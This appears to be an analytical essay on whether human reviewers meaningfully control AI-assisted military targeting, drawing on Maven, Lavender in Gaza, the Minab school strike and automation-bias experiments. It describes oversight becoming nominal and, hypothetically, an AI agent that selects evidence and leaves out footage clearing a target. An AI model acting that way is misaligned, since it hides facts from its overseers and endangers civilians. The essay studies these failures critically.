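A nomination often rests on written reports as well as images. A Pentagon spokesperson said Maven can search large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. At one point during the Iran war, daily use reached about 20 billion tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process. CSIS also describes Maven Threads, a tool that lets users analyse documents they upload.

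A summary can change how strong evidence appears without inventing any sources. Suppose an informant of unknown reliability has heard from a cousin that "something long" is parked in a yard, and a nine-day-old satellite image shows a vehicle there. A model might condense this to "Human reporting and imagery indicate a launcher in the yard." Both sources are real, but the summary omits that the report is hearsay and the image is old, and it turns a vague description into a launcher. A reviewer can discover this only by opening the original report and image.

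Summaries can also help the reviewer. In an example from Davidovic, a drone sees four vehicles, a patrol reports a "small convoy" and an intercepted message about fuel suggests a different number. Older software might average or discard the conflicting figures, whereas a language model's summary could include the disagreement and flag it as potentially important. But if the model picks the most likely number and reports it as fact, the reviewer never learns that the sources disagreed.

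A mistake in one document may then be repeated in others. If one model writes an overconfident summary and another uses it to draft the justification for the strike, the lawyer reads a justification based on that same overconfident account. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what its staffs had produced in the Iran war, so the military's use of such summaries is documented, but their effect on any particular strike is not.

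### One source on several screens

People normally trust a claim more when several sources agree, which is reasonable if the sources are independent. In a command centre, one piece of evidence can appear in several places and look like separate pieces.

Suppose an analyst thinks the vehicle in the yard is equally likely to be a launcher or a lorry. The force then intercepts a type of radio call that is four times as likely if the vehicle is a launcher as if it is a lorry. That four is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. The analyst multiplies the odds by this ratio, so 1 to 1 becomes 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance that the vehicle is a launcher.

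The radio call first appears in the panel for intercepted signals. The software also uses it to change the symbol on the map from "vehicle" to "probable launcher", and a language model includes it in the written summary. If the analyst treats the three screens as independent sources, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of about 98 percent.

The analyst learns nothing new from the screens after the first, so the correct figure is still 80 percent. Across 100 such targets, the staff would expect one or two mistakes but make about 20. Few people multiply odds in their heads, but an officer who thinks "three systems agree" is making roughly the same error, and colleagues who rely on the same screens may repeat it.

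According to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, Maven's interfaces "share a live, synchronized view of the Battlespace". This makes two units less likely to attack the same target or lose track of each other. Before Maven, analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. That was slow and didn't guarantee independent information, but the analyst at least knew which terminal each printout came from.

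Well-designed software can record where each item originated and count it only once, but it is unclear from public descriptions whether Maven does this. The shared view is documented, but double counting by its users is a plausible inference.

### Less time for each review

A careful reviewer could catch many of these problems by opening the original video, checking the age of a report or asking where a symbol came from. This takes time, and software can produce recommendations faster than people can check them.

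If each of the six reviewers in a cell needs 30 minutes to check an item properly, together they can check 12 an hour. If the system sends 60 an hour, their combined 360 minutes of working time allow six minutes per item. The force would need 30 reviewers to keep the half-hour review. If the six still took 30 minutes per item, the backlog would grow by 48 items an hour and reach 384 after an eight-hour shift.

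A reviewer who has six minutes instead of thirty will probably drop some checks rather than do them all faster. Suppose the full review includes five minutes on the nomination itself, ten on older imagery, ten on the original reports and five on a discussion with a colleague. With six minutes, the reviewer reads the nomination and has one minute left. The reviewer is most likely to skip the steps that draw on material the software didn't select, so a heavy workload makes all the earlier problems harder to detect.

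Real headquarters may face greater pressure. Probasco reports that US Army leaders hope firing units will be able to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. At 30 minutes per decision, this would take 500 reviewers. The six in the example would have about 22 seconds for each. Some dismissals do take only seconds, and a large force would spread the work over many cells, but reviewers would probably still not have time to look at the original evidence for most decisions.

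CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It bases this claim on features that let users validate the software's labels, but cites no measurement of how well users validate them. High volume is the best-documented of the six mechanisms because the Pentagon publicises it. There is no public information on how much it shortened individual reviews over Iran.

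### How overloaded staff cope

Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, tried to predict what people would do in this position. Their article's page in War Room, the college's online journal, now shows the date 9 September 2026, but the journal's archive lists it under 12 September 2024, and a follow-up by Gerras, Hill and Spahr (2024) also places the series in that month. The article is therefore a forecast made well before the Iran war, although the later date could make it look like a comment on the war.

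Hill and Gerras compare military reviewers to Lucy and Ethel in the American television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps getting faster. The two women hide the chocolates they can't wrap in their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to speed up. Hill and Gerras argue that overloaded officers can ask for help, give up or improvise. Help is scarce when everybody is overloaded, and military culture discourages giving up, so many will improvise. The article describes three ways they do this.

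First, officers may bundle decisions, approving a group of recommendations as a single item. Our six reviewers could sort the 60 hourly recommendations into 12 bundles of five and spend half an hour on each bundle. The log would show 12 approvals an hour, each after the thirty-minute review the procedure requires, but each target would get only six minutes. Hill and Gerras argue that bundling turns a human in the loop into a human on the loop in practice, because people decide only at a higher level and the software determines the details.

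Reviewers may also defer to the system, accepting its recommendations without the scrutiny the procedure requires. They could check 12 items fully and approve the other 48 without a proper check. Hill and Gerras cite an Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target from the Lavender system. The American officer who accepted Maven's detections in rapid succession may have been doing something similar, though his account doesn't show whether he had good grounds for accepting them.

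The least visible response is to change the system's settings without permission. Hill and Gerras list four kinds of setting that a tired officer might alter:

- The priority of a decision, so that a more junior person handles it.
- The time allowed for a response, so that the backlog no longer counts as late.
- The amount of information on the screen, so that each item takes less time to read.
- The level of automation, so that the software handles more items without asking anyone.

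These settings differ in how much harm they do. More time to respond could improve a review, although other units may be waiting for the answer. Less information makes the review worse, while approvals continue as before. Changing the level of automation removes the reviewer. If an officer let every alert scored above 90 percent go through, and the air-defence system in the earlier example still scored each of its alerts at 94 percent, 594 false alerts would pass with no human check, while commanders would still believe that a person had looked at each one.

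Hill and Gerras add that such changes spread in a system whose parts depend closely on one another. A shortcut at one desk alters the work at others, and a change made for one bad night can become routine.

The evidence for the three behaviours is uneven. Deference has some support from the testimony of people who used these systems in war. For bundling and unauthorised changes to settings, Hill and Gerras offer a psychological argument but no military example. The argument is believable, since people in many jobs take shortcuts when overworked, but it doesn't show how common either behaviour is.

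They conclude that human approval will probably fail in high-intensity war, and that weapons able to kill without it are therefore probably inevitable. This conclusion is also open to challenge, because it assumes that nobody can reduce each reviewer's workload. A force planning an air campaign can often accept a lower daily total of targets or assign more reviewers.

### When an AI agent chooses the evidence

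The software so far has mostly followed rules and thresholds that people set in advance. An agent based on a language model is less constrained. It breaks a goal into steps, uses tools such as databases or sensors, checks the results and tries again until it determines that it has met the goal. Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that human judgment has no real effect in some parts of the targeting process when such agents are used.

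She identifies four features that make agents both useful and dangerous. They take the initiative, for example by sending another drone without asking. They interpret messy data and ordinary language. They turn a commander's goal into smaller goals and reorder them as the situation develops. They remember past events, which can alter how they treat new ones. An agent might recall that shade from trees once made a certain vehicle look a different colour, and so accept a lower confidence score the next time. Engineers can write a rule about when the agent must consult a person, but a language model may still have to interpret the rule.

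She then argues that human judgment counts only if it is a key part of the explanation for what happened. In her account, why a force hit one target and not another depends largely on how someone collected and analysed the data. If an AI agent does that work, the agent's work is the main explanation for the strike, and the officer's approval adds little to it.

Davidovic illustrates this with a police officer who tells a prosecutor that the suspect was near the scene and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video proving the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person in good faith. To explain the mistake, we would look at what the officer left out rather than at who signed the charge. In her summary of the paper, Davidovic concludes that reasoning over a subset of evidence chosen by an agent "is not the same as exercising independent judgment".

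The example is convincing about the prosecutor, but the police officer who selects the evidence is human. It therefore shows that selecting evidence gives power over a decision, whoever does the selecting. Generals have always relied on staffs to decide what goes into a briefing. If people could never judge independently when others select their evidence, commanders would hardly ever have exercised independent judgment.

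Davidovic could reasonably reply that when a human analyst selects the evidence, human judgment still explains the outcome, even if it isn't the general's. Investigators can ask the analyst why a video was missing, and a court can hold the analyst responsible. If an AI agent selects the evidence, that part of the explanation may involve no human judgment. This difference matters for responsibility, but it doesn't show that the approving officer is less able to spot a mistake, since a dishonest or careless analyst can mislead an officer just as badly.

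The counterfactual test is more useful here. Suppose an agent nominates the timber lorry as a launcher and leaves out the footage of the crane. An officer who can see only the agent's file will approve the strike, however carefully she reads. Another officer opens the camera archive, finds the crane and cancels the strike. Both officers worked from the agent's file, but the second also had independent access to the evidence and used it. Davidovic's claim holds for the first officer but is too strong as a general rule.

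Even with access, the second officer can find an omission only if she suspects that something is missing, knows where to look and has time to search. She can't check everything in hundreds of feeds, and an agent's polished explanation may give her no reason to look for one.

Davidovic also argues that people could not supervise the agent without help as it works, because it processes too much for anyone to follow in real time. Supervisors would need another AI tool, and would end up judging whether the agents perform well rather than whether the evidence supports a strike. This seems right for live supervision, but she is less persuasive when she doubts that people could review the work afterwards without an agent. An investigator can spend a day on the original data behind a single strike, although investigators could not do this for thousands of strikes.

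Others object that people still exercise judgment when they design and test the system. Davidovic gives this judgment some weight, but thinks it is too distant from a particular strike to explain it, because the agent's plans and memory change after testing. How much these changes matter depends on how the agent is built. A developer could fix its list of sources, clear its memory after each task and require human approval when a score falls below a set level, using ordinary code that no language model interprets. Davidovic recommends keeping some controls of this kind. They would also remove some of the flexibility that makes the agent attractive.

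It is not publicly known whether any armed force already lets an AI agent select the evidence for its strikes. Davidovic concedes that there is no public evidence that Lattice is built around a language-model agent. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 sets out an intention to use agents in battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Maven includes a tool for creating AI assistants, and Breaking Defense reports that the Pentagon's AI tools let amateurs build "semi-autonomous" agents for routine tasks. Such tasks could range from harmless ones, such as filing reports, to collecting the documents that a targeteer reads before nominating a strike.

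## How often do people catch the machine's errors in experiments?

Experimenters can deliberately make a machine give wrong answers and count how many people notice. In a real command centre, staff may learn which recommendations were wrong only after the strike, or never, so experiments are one of the few ways to measure how well reviewers catch errors. Few experiments have involved soldiers, and results vary widely. In one, future officers rarely switched from their own answer to the machine's wrong one. In another, people who consulted a chatbot accepted its wrong answers about three-quarters of the time.

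### Cadets, aircraft and wrong advice

The experiment with future officers took place at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course to take a survey, and 236 completed it in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, selected from an earlier survey, who were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

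Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then judged ten aircraft, under a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and with some features partly or fully hidden. After giving their first answer, they usually saw a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

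Kahn and colleagues measured errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide, and only when the advice came from the "AI". Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the public in 9.0 percent. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, which the researchers count as algorithm aversion.

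The same paper gives much higher figures for automation bias, 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The lower figures are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. The higher figures estimate how likely a person is to follow the AI when it is wrong, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and background in AI. Even without the adjustments, we can get close to them by assuming that half of the advice was wrong:

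| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to a wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds with wrong advice, if half was wrong | 258 | 796 |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |

The higher figures are more useful for judging a reviewer because they show what happens when a recommendation is wrong. But they are less certain than they look. The cadets' figure is based on about 20 errors, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

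The 45 percent for rejected advice is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked for rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals seem too large for that. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which makes about 524 easier rounds with advice. The reported total is 516, so it probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start and stayed right would then count as having rejected correct advice.

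If the AI's advice was correct in half of the 516 rounds, cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those (about 258) rounds, or 89 percent. Such a high rate is unsurprising if most of them had already given the right answer, but would mean they were extremely stubborn if they had all disagreed with the AI. The figure is therefore poor evidence that officers reject nearly half of the good advice they get. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

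### Why the cadets did better

The gap between the groups may be partly due to the cadets being better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, whereas the public got 52 percent, about the same as guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, so skill is unlikely to explain all of it, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

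Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have helped the cadets. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and were more doubtful that it is more accurate than people. But neither background in AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who would follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for which group a person was in. The result would also fit the simpler explanation that West Point selects capable students who take an exercise about enemy aircraft seriously.

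The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when told testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made a negligible difference. Kahn and colleagues see this pattern as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which is reasonable as a description of the cadets' attitudes. But the "tested" adviser had no better record than the other one, so relying on the label did not help the cadets find the right answer.

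The experiment still differed from work in a command centre. The participants were cadets rather than serving staff, and they judged one aircraft at a time with no others waiting. Every round showed them an aircraft to classify, so the experiment could not test whether they would miss something that the machine had failed to flag.

The two surveys also took place three years apart, the public's in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the cadets' in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising a wing shape requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The first point is convincing, but the second is less so, because people's trust in AI may have changed even if their understanding has not.

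The order of events probably matters more. Participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, which is a proposed remedy for automation bias. An analyst using Maven, by contrast, sees the video with the yellow box already on it. The cadets' error rate may therefore be lower than it would be among equally able people who saw the machine's answer first.

### The effect of a little knowledge

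The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a larger study that gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. It examined how people's background in AI, measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience, affects their reliance on it.

In the version published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn report that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little more and levelled off among those who knew the most. The pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

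If this also holds for soldiers, a short course on AI could make a wary reviewer overconfident. The study is only indirect evidence for that, because it compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course. It also included few real experts, as only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

The West Point analysis found that AI background made no difference to errors, but it covered only 870 rounds and tested for a steady rise or fall in errors as background increased. Such a test can miss bias that first rises and then levels off.

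### When the wrong answer looks right

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania found far heavier reliance on AI with a different kind of task. They call this reliance "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, published in January 2026 according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. Some participants answered reasoning questions alone, and others had a ChatGPT assistant they could consult. According to Winsome Marketing, hidden instructions made the assistant give correct answers to some questions and confident, intuitive but wrong answers to others.

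In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people immediately think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. If an assistant confidently answers "10 cents", it confirms what the user already half believes.

Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports an experiment in which 359 people followed the assistant's correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and its wrong advice 79.8 percent. They rejected about 20 percent of the wrong answers and 7 percent of the right ones. This is better than rejecting answers at random, but a reviewer with real control would have to reject most of the wrong ones. Digital Today reports that people accepted 73.2 percent of wrong answers, a figure that may be an average over several experiments.

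Using the assistant was optional, and a little over half of the participants used it. The acceptance rates probably describe this group, who may have trusted the assistant more than the others did. The same kind of selection can occur in a command centre, where the officers who use a language model most may be the least inclined to doubt it.

In another experiment, 485 participants had a 30-second countdown for each question. Digital Today reports that people accepted the AI's answers more readily as time pressure grew, and less readily when they received rewards and immediate feedback. Military reviewers often work under time pressure without that feedback, and someone who approves a strike on a supposed launcher may never find out that it was a lorry.

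### Experiments on approving strikes

People may be more careful with a machine's advice when a mistake could kill someone than when they are solving puzzles. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested this with a replica of a real AI targeting system in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

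Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, and he complains that legal scholars often assume it without testing.

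The complaint is fair, but the comparison he describes shows whether people trust a machine less than a human colleague, not whether they notice its mistakes. Suppose participants approve 60 percent of bad strikes when the system recommends them and 70 percent of the same strikes when an officer does. They would appear averse to the algorithm, but they would still approve most of the bad strikes.

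For the same reason, it is unclear whether the extra detail improved participants' judgment. It may have helped them see which recommendations were sound, or just made them more willing to approve them. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Shereshevsky also cautions that the experiment is a single study with clear limitations.

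In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They read nine randomly assembled scenarios about a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology, and rated their trust in the technology after each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control, 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous, and 0.47 when the civilian death toll was highest.

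Lushenko concludes that officers do not defer to machines uncritically, and his results do show that their opinions of a system depend on what it does and how well. But the scenarios told the officers how precise the system was and how many civilians had died. A reviewer deciding on a strike cannot yet know the second and may not know the first. The survey also did not ask the officers to find errors. An officer who sincerely says he distrusts a system could still approve its recommendations when he is anxious and short of sleep in a crisis, conditions that Lushenko acknowledges his survey did not reproduce.

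### Why a more accurate machine can be harder to check

The officers Lushenko studied sensibly trusted precise systems more, but that trust can make people worse at catching the mistakes such systems still make.

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described how people let an automated aid replace their own search for information. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people consistently made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The aids in those studies were simpler than today's systems, but the likely reasons for the effect do not depend on the type of software.

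One likely reason is that checking stops seeming worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer handles 40 recommendations a day. If 10 percent are wrong, there are four errors to find on an average day and hardly ever a day without one. If the error rate falls to 1 percent, about two days out of three have no errors at all. Each check takes as long as before but is a tenth as likely to reveal a mistake. After a few weeks, even a conscientious reviewer may start to skip checks.

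The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. Developers can usually fix the obvious mistakes first, such as a model that labels barns as tanks. The errors left will probably include more that also fool people, such as lorries that look like launchers. Kahn and colleagues note that current AI often produces plausible but false outputs instead of failing obviously.

A more accurate machine can still lead to fewer wrong strikes, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers catch 70 of those, so 30 get through. A better system makes only 10 errors in 1,000, but its reviewers have become less alert and catch 2 of them, so 8 get through. The improvement comes from the machine, and human control has become mostly nominal because reviewers now stop only 20 percent of errors instead of 70 percent.

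The advantage can disappear if the force uses its new system to process more targets. With 5,000 recommendations, the better system makes 50 errors and the reviewers catch 10, so 40 get through, which is more than before. A sudden drop in accuracy is also dangerous. If snow pushes the error rate back up to 10 percent and the reviewers still catch only one error in five, 80 wrong recommendations in every 1,000 will get through. These catch rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones for a system such as Maven.

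The West Point experiment could hardly have revealed this effect, because about half of the advice was wrong and each cadet judged only ten aircraft. A realistic test would need hundreds of recommendations, very few of them wrong, and would have to last long enough for reviewers to get bored.

Reviewers can also make an accurate system worse by overriding it when it is right. Lushenko cites recent research, including a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI working together tend to do worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person therefore does not guarantee fewer mistakes, because that person needs knowledge that the machine lacks, or at least needs to be good at recognising when it is wrong.

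### Why the results differ

The cadets followed wrong advice about 8 percent of the time, and the Pennsylvania participants about 80 percent. Military training may explain some of this difference but can't explain all of it, since the young civilians who did the aircraft task followed wrong advice only about 18 percent of the time. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap.

In the aircraft task, participants could see the evidence on the screen and had already given an answer, so following wrong advice meant changing their minds. The Pennsylvania participants could ask the assistant before thinking about the question. Any first intuition they had probably matched the assistant's wrong answer. To discover the mistake, they had to do the reasoning that using the assistant let them skip.

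Time limits also affect these tasks differently. Their length matters less than whether they leave enough time for the check that would expose the error. The aircraft task allowed at most 10 seconds, a third of the Pennsylvania limit, but comparing a wing with a picture takes only a few seconds. The Pennsylvania limit of 30 seconds can be too short for someone who first has to realise that an obvious answer is wrong.

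In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw also argues that showing people a ready-made AI answer tests a different behaviour from letting them decide when and how to consult a live assistant. Command centres involve both, since Maven shows analysts detections they did not ask for and its language models answer questions that users choose to ask.

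An analyst who compares a yellow box with the video is in roughly the same position as the cadets, except that the analyst sees the machine's answer first. A lawyer who reads a justification drafted by a language model is closer to the Pennsylvania participants. The text is fluent and plausible, and the lawyer may have to go back to the original reports and reason through the case again to find a mistake. The lawyer would therefore probably miss more errors than the analyst, although none of these experiments compared the two.

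## What happened when people reviewed AI-assisted targets in Gaza and Iran?

Unlike experimenters, who choose which answers are wrong, outsiders investigating a real strike have to identify errors from satellite images, survivors and anonymous officials. The two best-documented cases, Gaza and Iran, involve quite different failures. In Gaza, officers reportedly approved AI-selected targets within seconds. In Iran, several groups of specialists reviewed a target, and apparently none realised it was a school.

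### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that early in the war the system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army let officers treat those names as targets without studying the evidence behind them.

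One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing but a "stamp of approval". Reviewers mainly used this time to check that the target was a man, because the two groups' armed wings have no women. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the magazine's reports that these officers were a "rubber stamp" and that the error rate was up to 10 percent.

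That error rate came from a sample. The officers said staff had checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that about 90 percent of these people had links to Hamas. The army then approved the system for wide use. If the sample's error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. That figure is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and its strikes also killed people who were never on it.

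Twenty seconds can be long enough to review a recommendation. The West Point cadets had at most ten seconds to classify an aircraft and seldom followed wrong advice. But they could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas checking a target's sex detects only one kind of mistake. Suppose Lavender confuses a militant with a cousin who now uses the militant's old phone. The officer approves the strike because the cousin is a man, and would have caught the mistake only if the phone had gone to a female relative. If the officers described their work accurately, their control over most wrong recommendations was nominal, and spending another minute on the same check would have made no difference.

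The Israeli military denied the core of this account. It said that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It also said that its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

Part of this dispute is about words, since what the officers call a machine that picks targets could be a database that combines many signs of membership. The disagreement about the reviews is more serious. A rule requiring an independent examination does not prove that an officer with dozens of names a day carried one out, and the accounts of six anonymous officers can't establish how the whole army worked. Records of how long each review took and how many names reviewers rejected would settle much of this disagreement, but the military has not published any.

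In December 2024 the Washington Post reported that officers had originally needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction by Lavender, and that the army reduced this to one when the war began. Some researchers read the Post's reporting as attributing many civilian deaths more to thresholds that commanders chose than to the software.

Requiring fewer confirmations can let many more mistakes through. If each piece of intelligence had a 20 percent chance of wrongly confirming a mistaken prediction, requiring two independent confirmations would let through 40 of every 1,000 mistaken predictions. Requiring only one would let through 200, even with the same software and reviewers. Commanders also decided how high a person had to score to appear on the list, and how many civilian deaths they would accept in a strike. According to the officers who spoke to +972, the limit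 early in the war was 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant.

This reading is plausible, and it means senior commanders may have had real control over the system while the officers who approved each name had very little. The software still mattered, because without it the army could hardly have produced a list of 37,000 names, and a low threshold would have applied to far fewer people.

### The school in Minab

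On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account of the decisions behind the strike is Bloomberg's investigation, which the Los Angeles Times also published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Satellite images and a UN investigation support the basic facts about the school and the attack. Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's own reviews relies on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

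A UN fact-finding mission reported that the Minab strike killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, but did not present this as a final count. In March, Livingstone had already attributed the figure of 168 to UN and Iranian officials.

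The mistake began years before the war. The school building once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful force in Iran's military. It was separated from the compound by a wall some time between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Livingstone. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The American target database still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

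In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the target database. Staff reviewed the site several times, but nobody corrected the entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late. Some of the American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was also 10 or 20 years old.

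It is less clear what the reviewers' satellite pictures showed. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on imagery about seven years old, in which the school did not appear. But a picture from 2019 should have included the wall and the painted pitch. The picture may have been somewhat older than reported, in which case the reviewers lacked this information, or it may have shown these features and the reviewers misread them as part of a base.

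Shortly before the war, diplomatic talks collapsed and the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express. They entered the Minab site into Maven with the others, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day.

Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. This work includes judging how well each target serves the operation's aims, so the figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent confirming what was on the site. The officials have not given a time for that.

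The site then went through the usual reviews by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers and commanders. Confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout, The New Indian Express reports. Each reviewer can do a competent job and still approve an attack on a school, because all of them start from the same false entry. A lawyer who reads "IRGC naval facility" can correctly conclude that such a facility is a lawful target, and a targeteer can correctly choose a missile that will destroy it.

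Several other checks might have exposed the error:

| Check | What it could have revealed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the 2019 note into the target database | Changes to the site | Nobody did it |
| Comparing old satellite images with current ones | New walls and a separate entrance | Unclear |
| Optional target vetting | Errors in the underlying intelligence | Unclear |
| Civilian-harm review | Civilians at or near the site | No member of the team reviewed the site |
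| Searching public sources | A school at this location | Analysts missed it or did not add it to the database |

Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, and American doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official, whom The Decoder quotes from an earlier Los Angeles Times report, found it unthinkable that a commander would skip it for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is not publicly known whether that review included vetting. If it did, the vetting also failed, which would be more worrying than if it had been skipped.

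The civilian-harm review is better documented. After a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to map the civilians around a target and look for less dangerous ways to strike it. Allam reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one.

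Such a review had become routine but was not mandatory. The officials blame its absence at Minab partly on the cuts and partly on a decision to keep the team out of planning. They do not claim that a review would have saved the school. A team working from the same database might have accepted the same label, although mapping the surrounding civilians would have given it a reason to re-examine the site.

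Haste probably weakened the last reviews. But if an imagery specialist needs half an hour to compare an old picture of a site with a new one, ten specialists on twelve-hour shifts could check a thousand targets in a little over four days. They could finish much sooner if they checked only the sites with the oldest pictures. The officials have not said how many specialists Central Command had, so this estimate shows only that a fast campaign can sometimes leave time for such a check. The database entry had also been wrong for about a decade, so there had been time to correct it before the campaign.

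The Minab strike was, in effect, an unplanned version of a test in which reviewers are given a planted error. The recommendation was wrong, evidence of the mistake existed, and people with authority to stop the strike did not stop it, so their control in this case was nominal. We cannot calculate a catch rate from this one failure because nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many other wrong targets the same reviewers removed from the list that week.

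### What staff expected of Maven

Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence behind a target, according to the officials in the inquiry. It isn't clear why they expected this, but Maven combines data from many sources, so a user might reasonably assume that it also compares them and flags disagreements.

Palantir rejects that view of its role. A spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people who know the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to rely on such tools for things the contracts don't promise.

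If the officials are right, this was a form of automation bias in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Users see no warning whether the software checked the data and found nothing or never checked at all. An analyst who believed that Maven checked for outdated intelligence would have been reassured to see no alert for Minab.

The evidence for this is still thin. The officials speak of "some" personnel and have not said whether any of them handled the Minab site. We also do not know whether anyone skipped a check because of this belief. Palantir has since built a function that looks for such inconsistencies, which suggests that users wanted one.

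### The case that people were to blame

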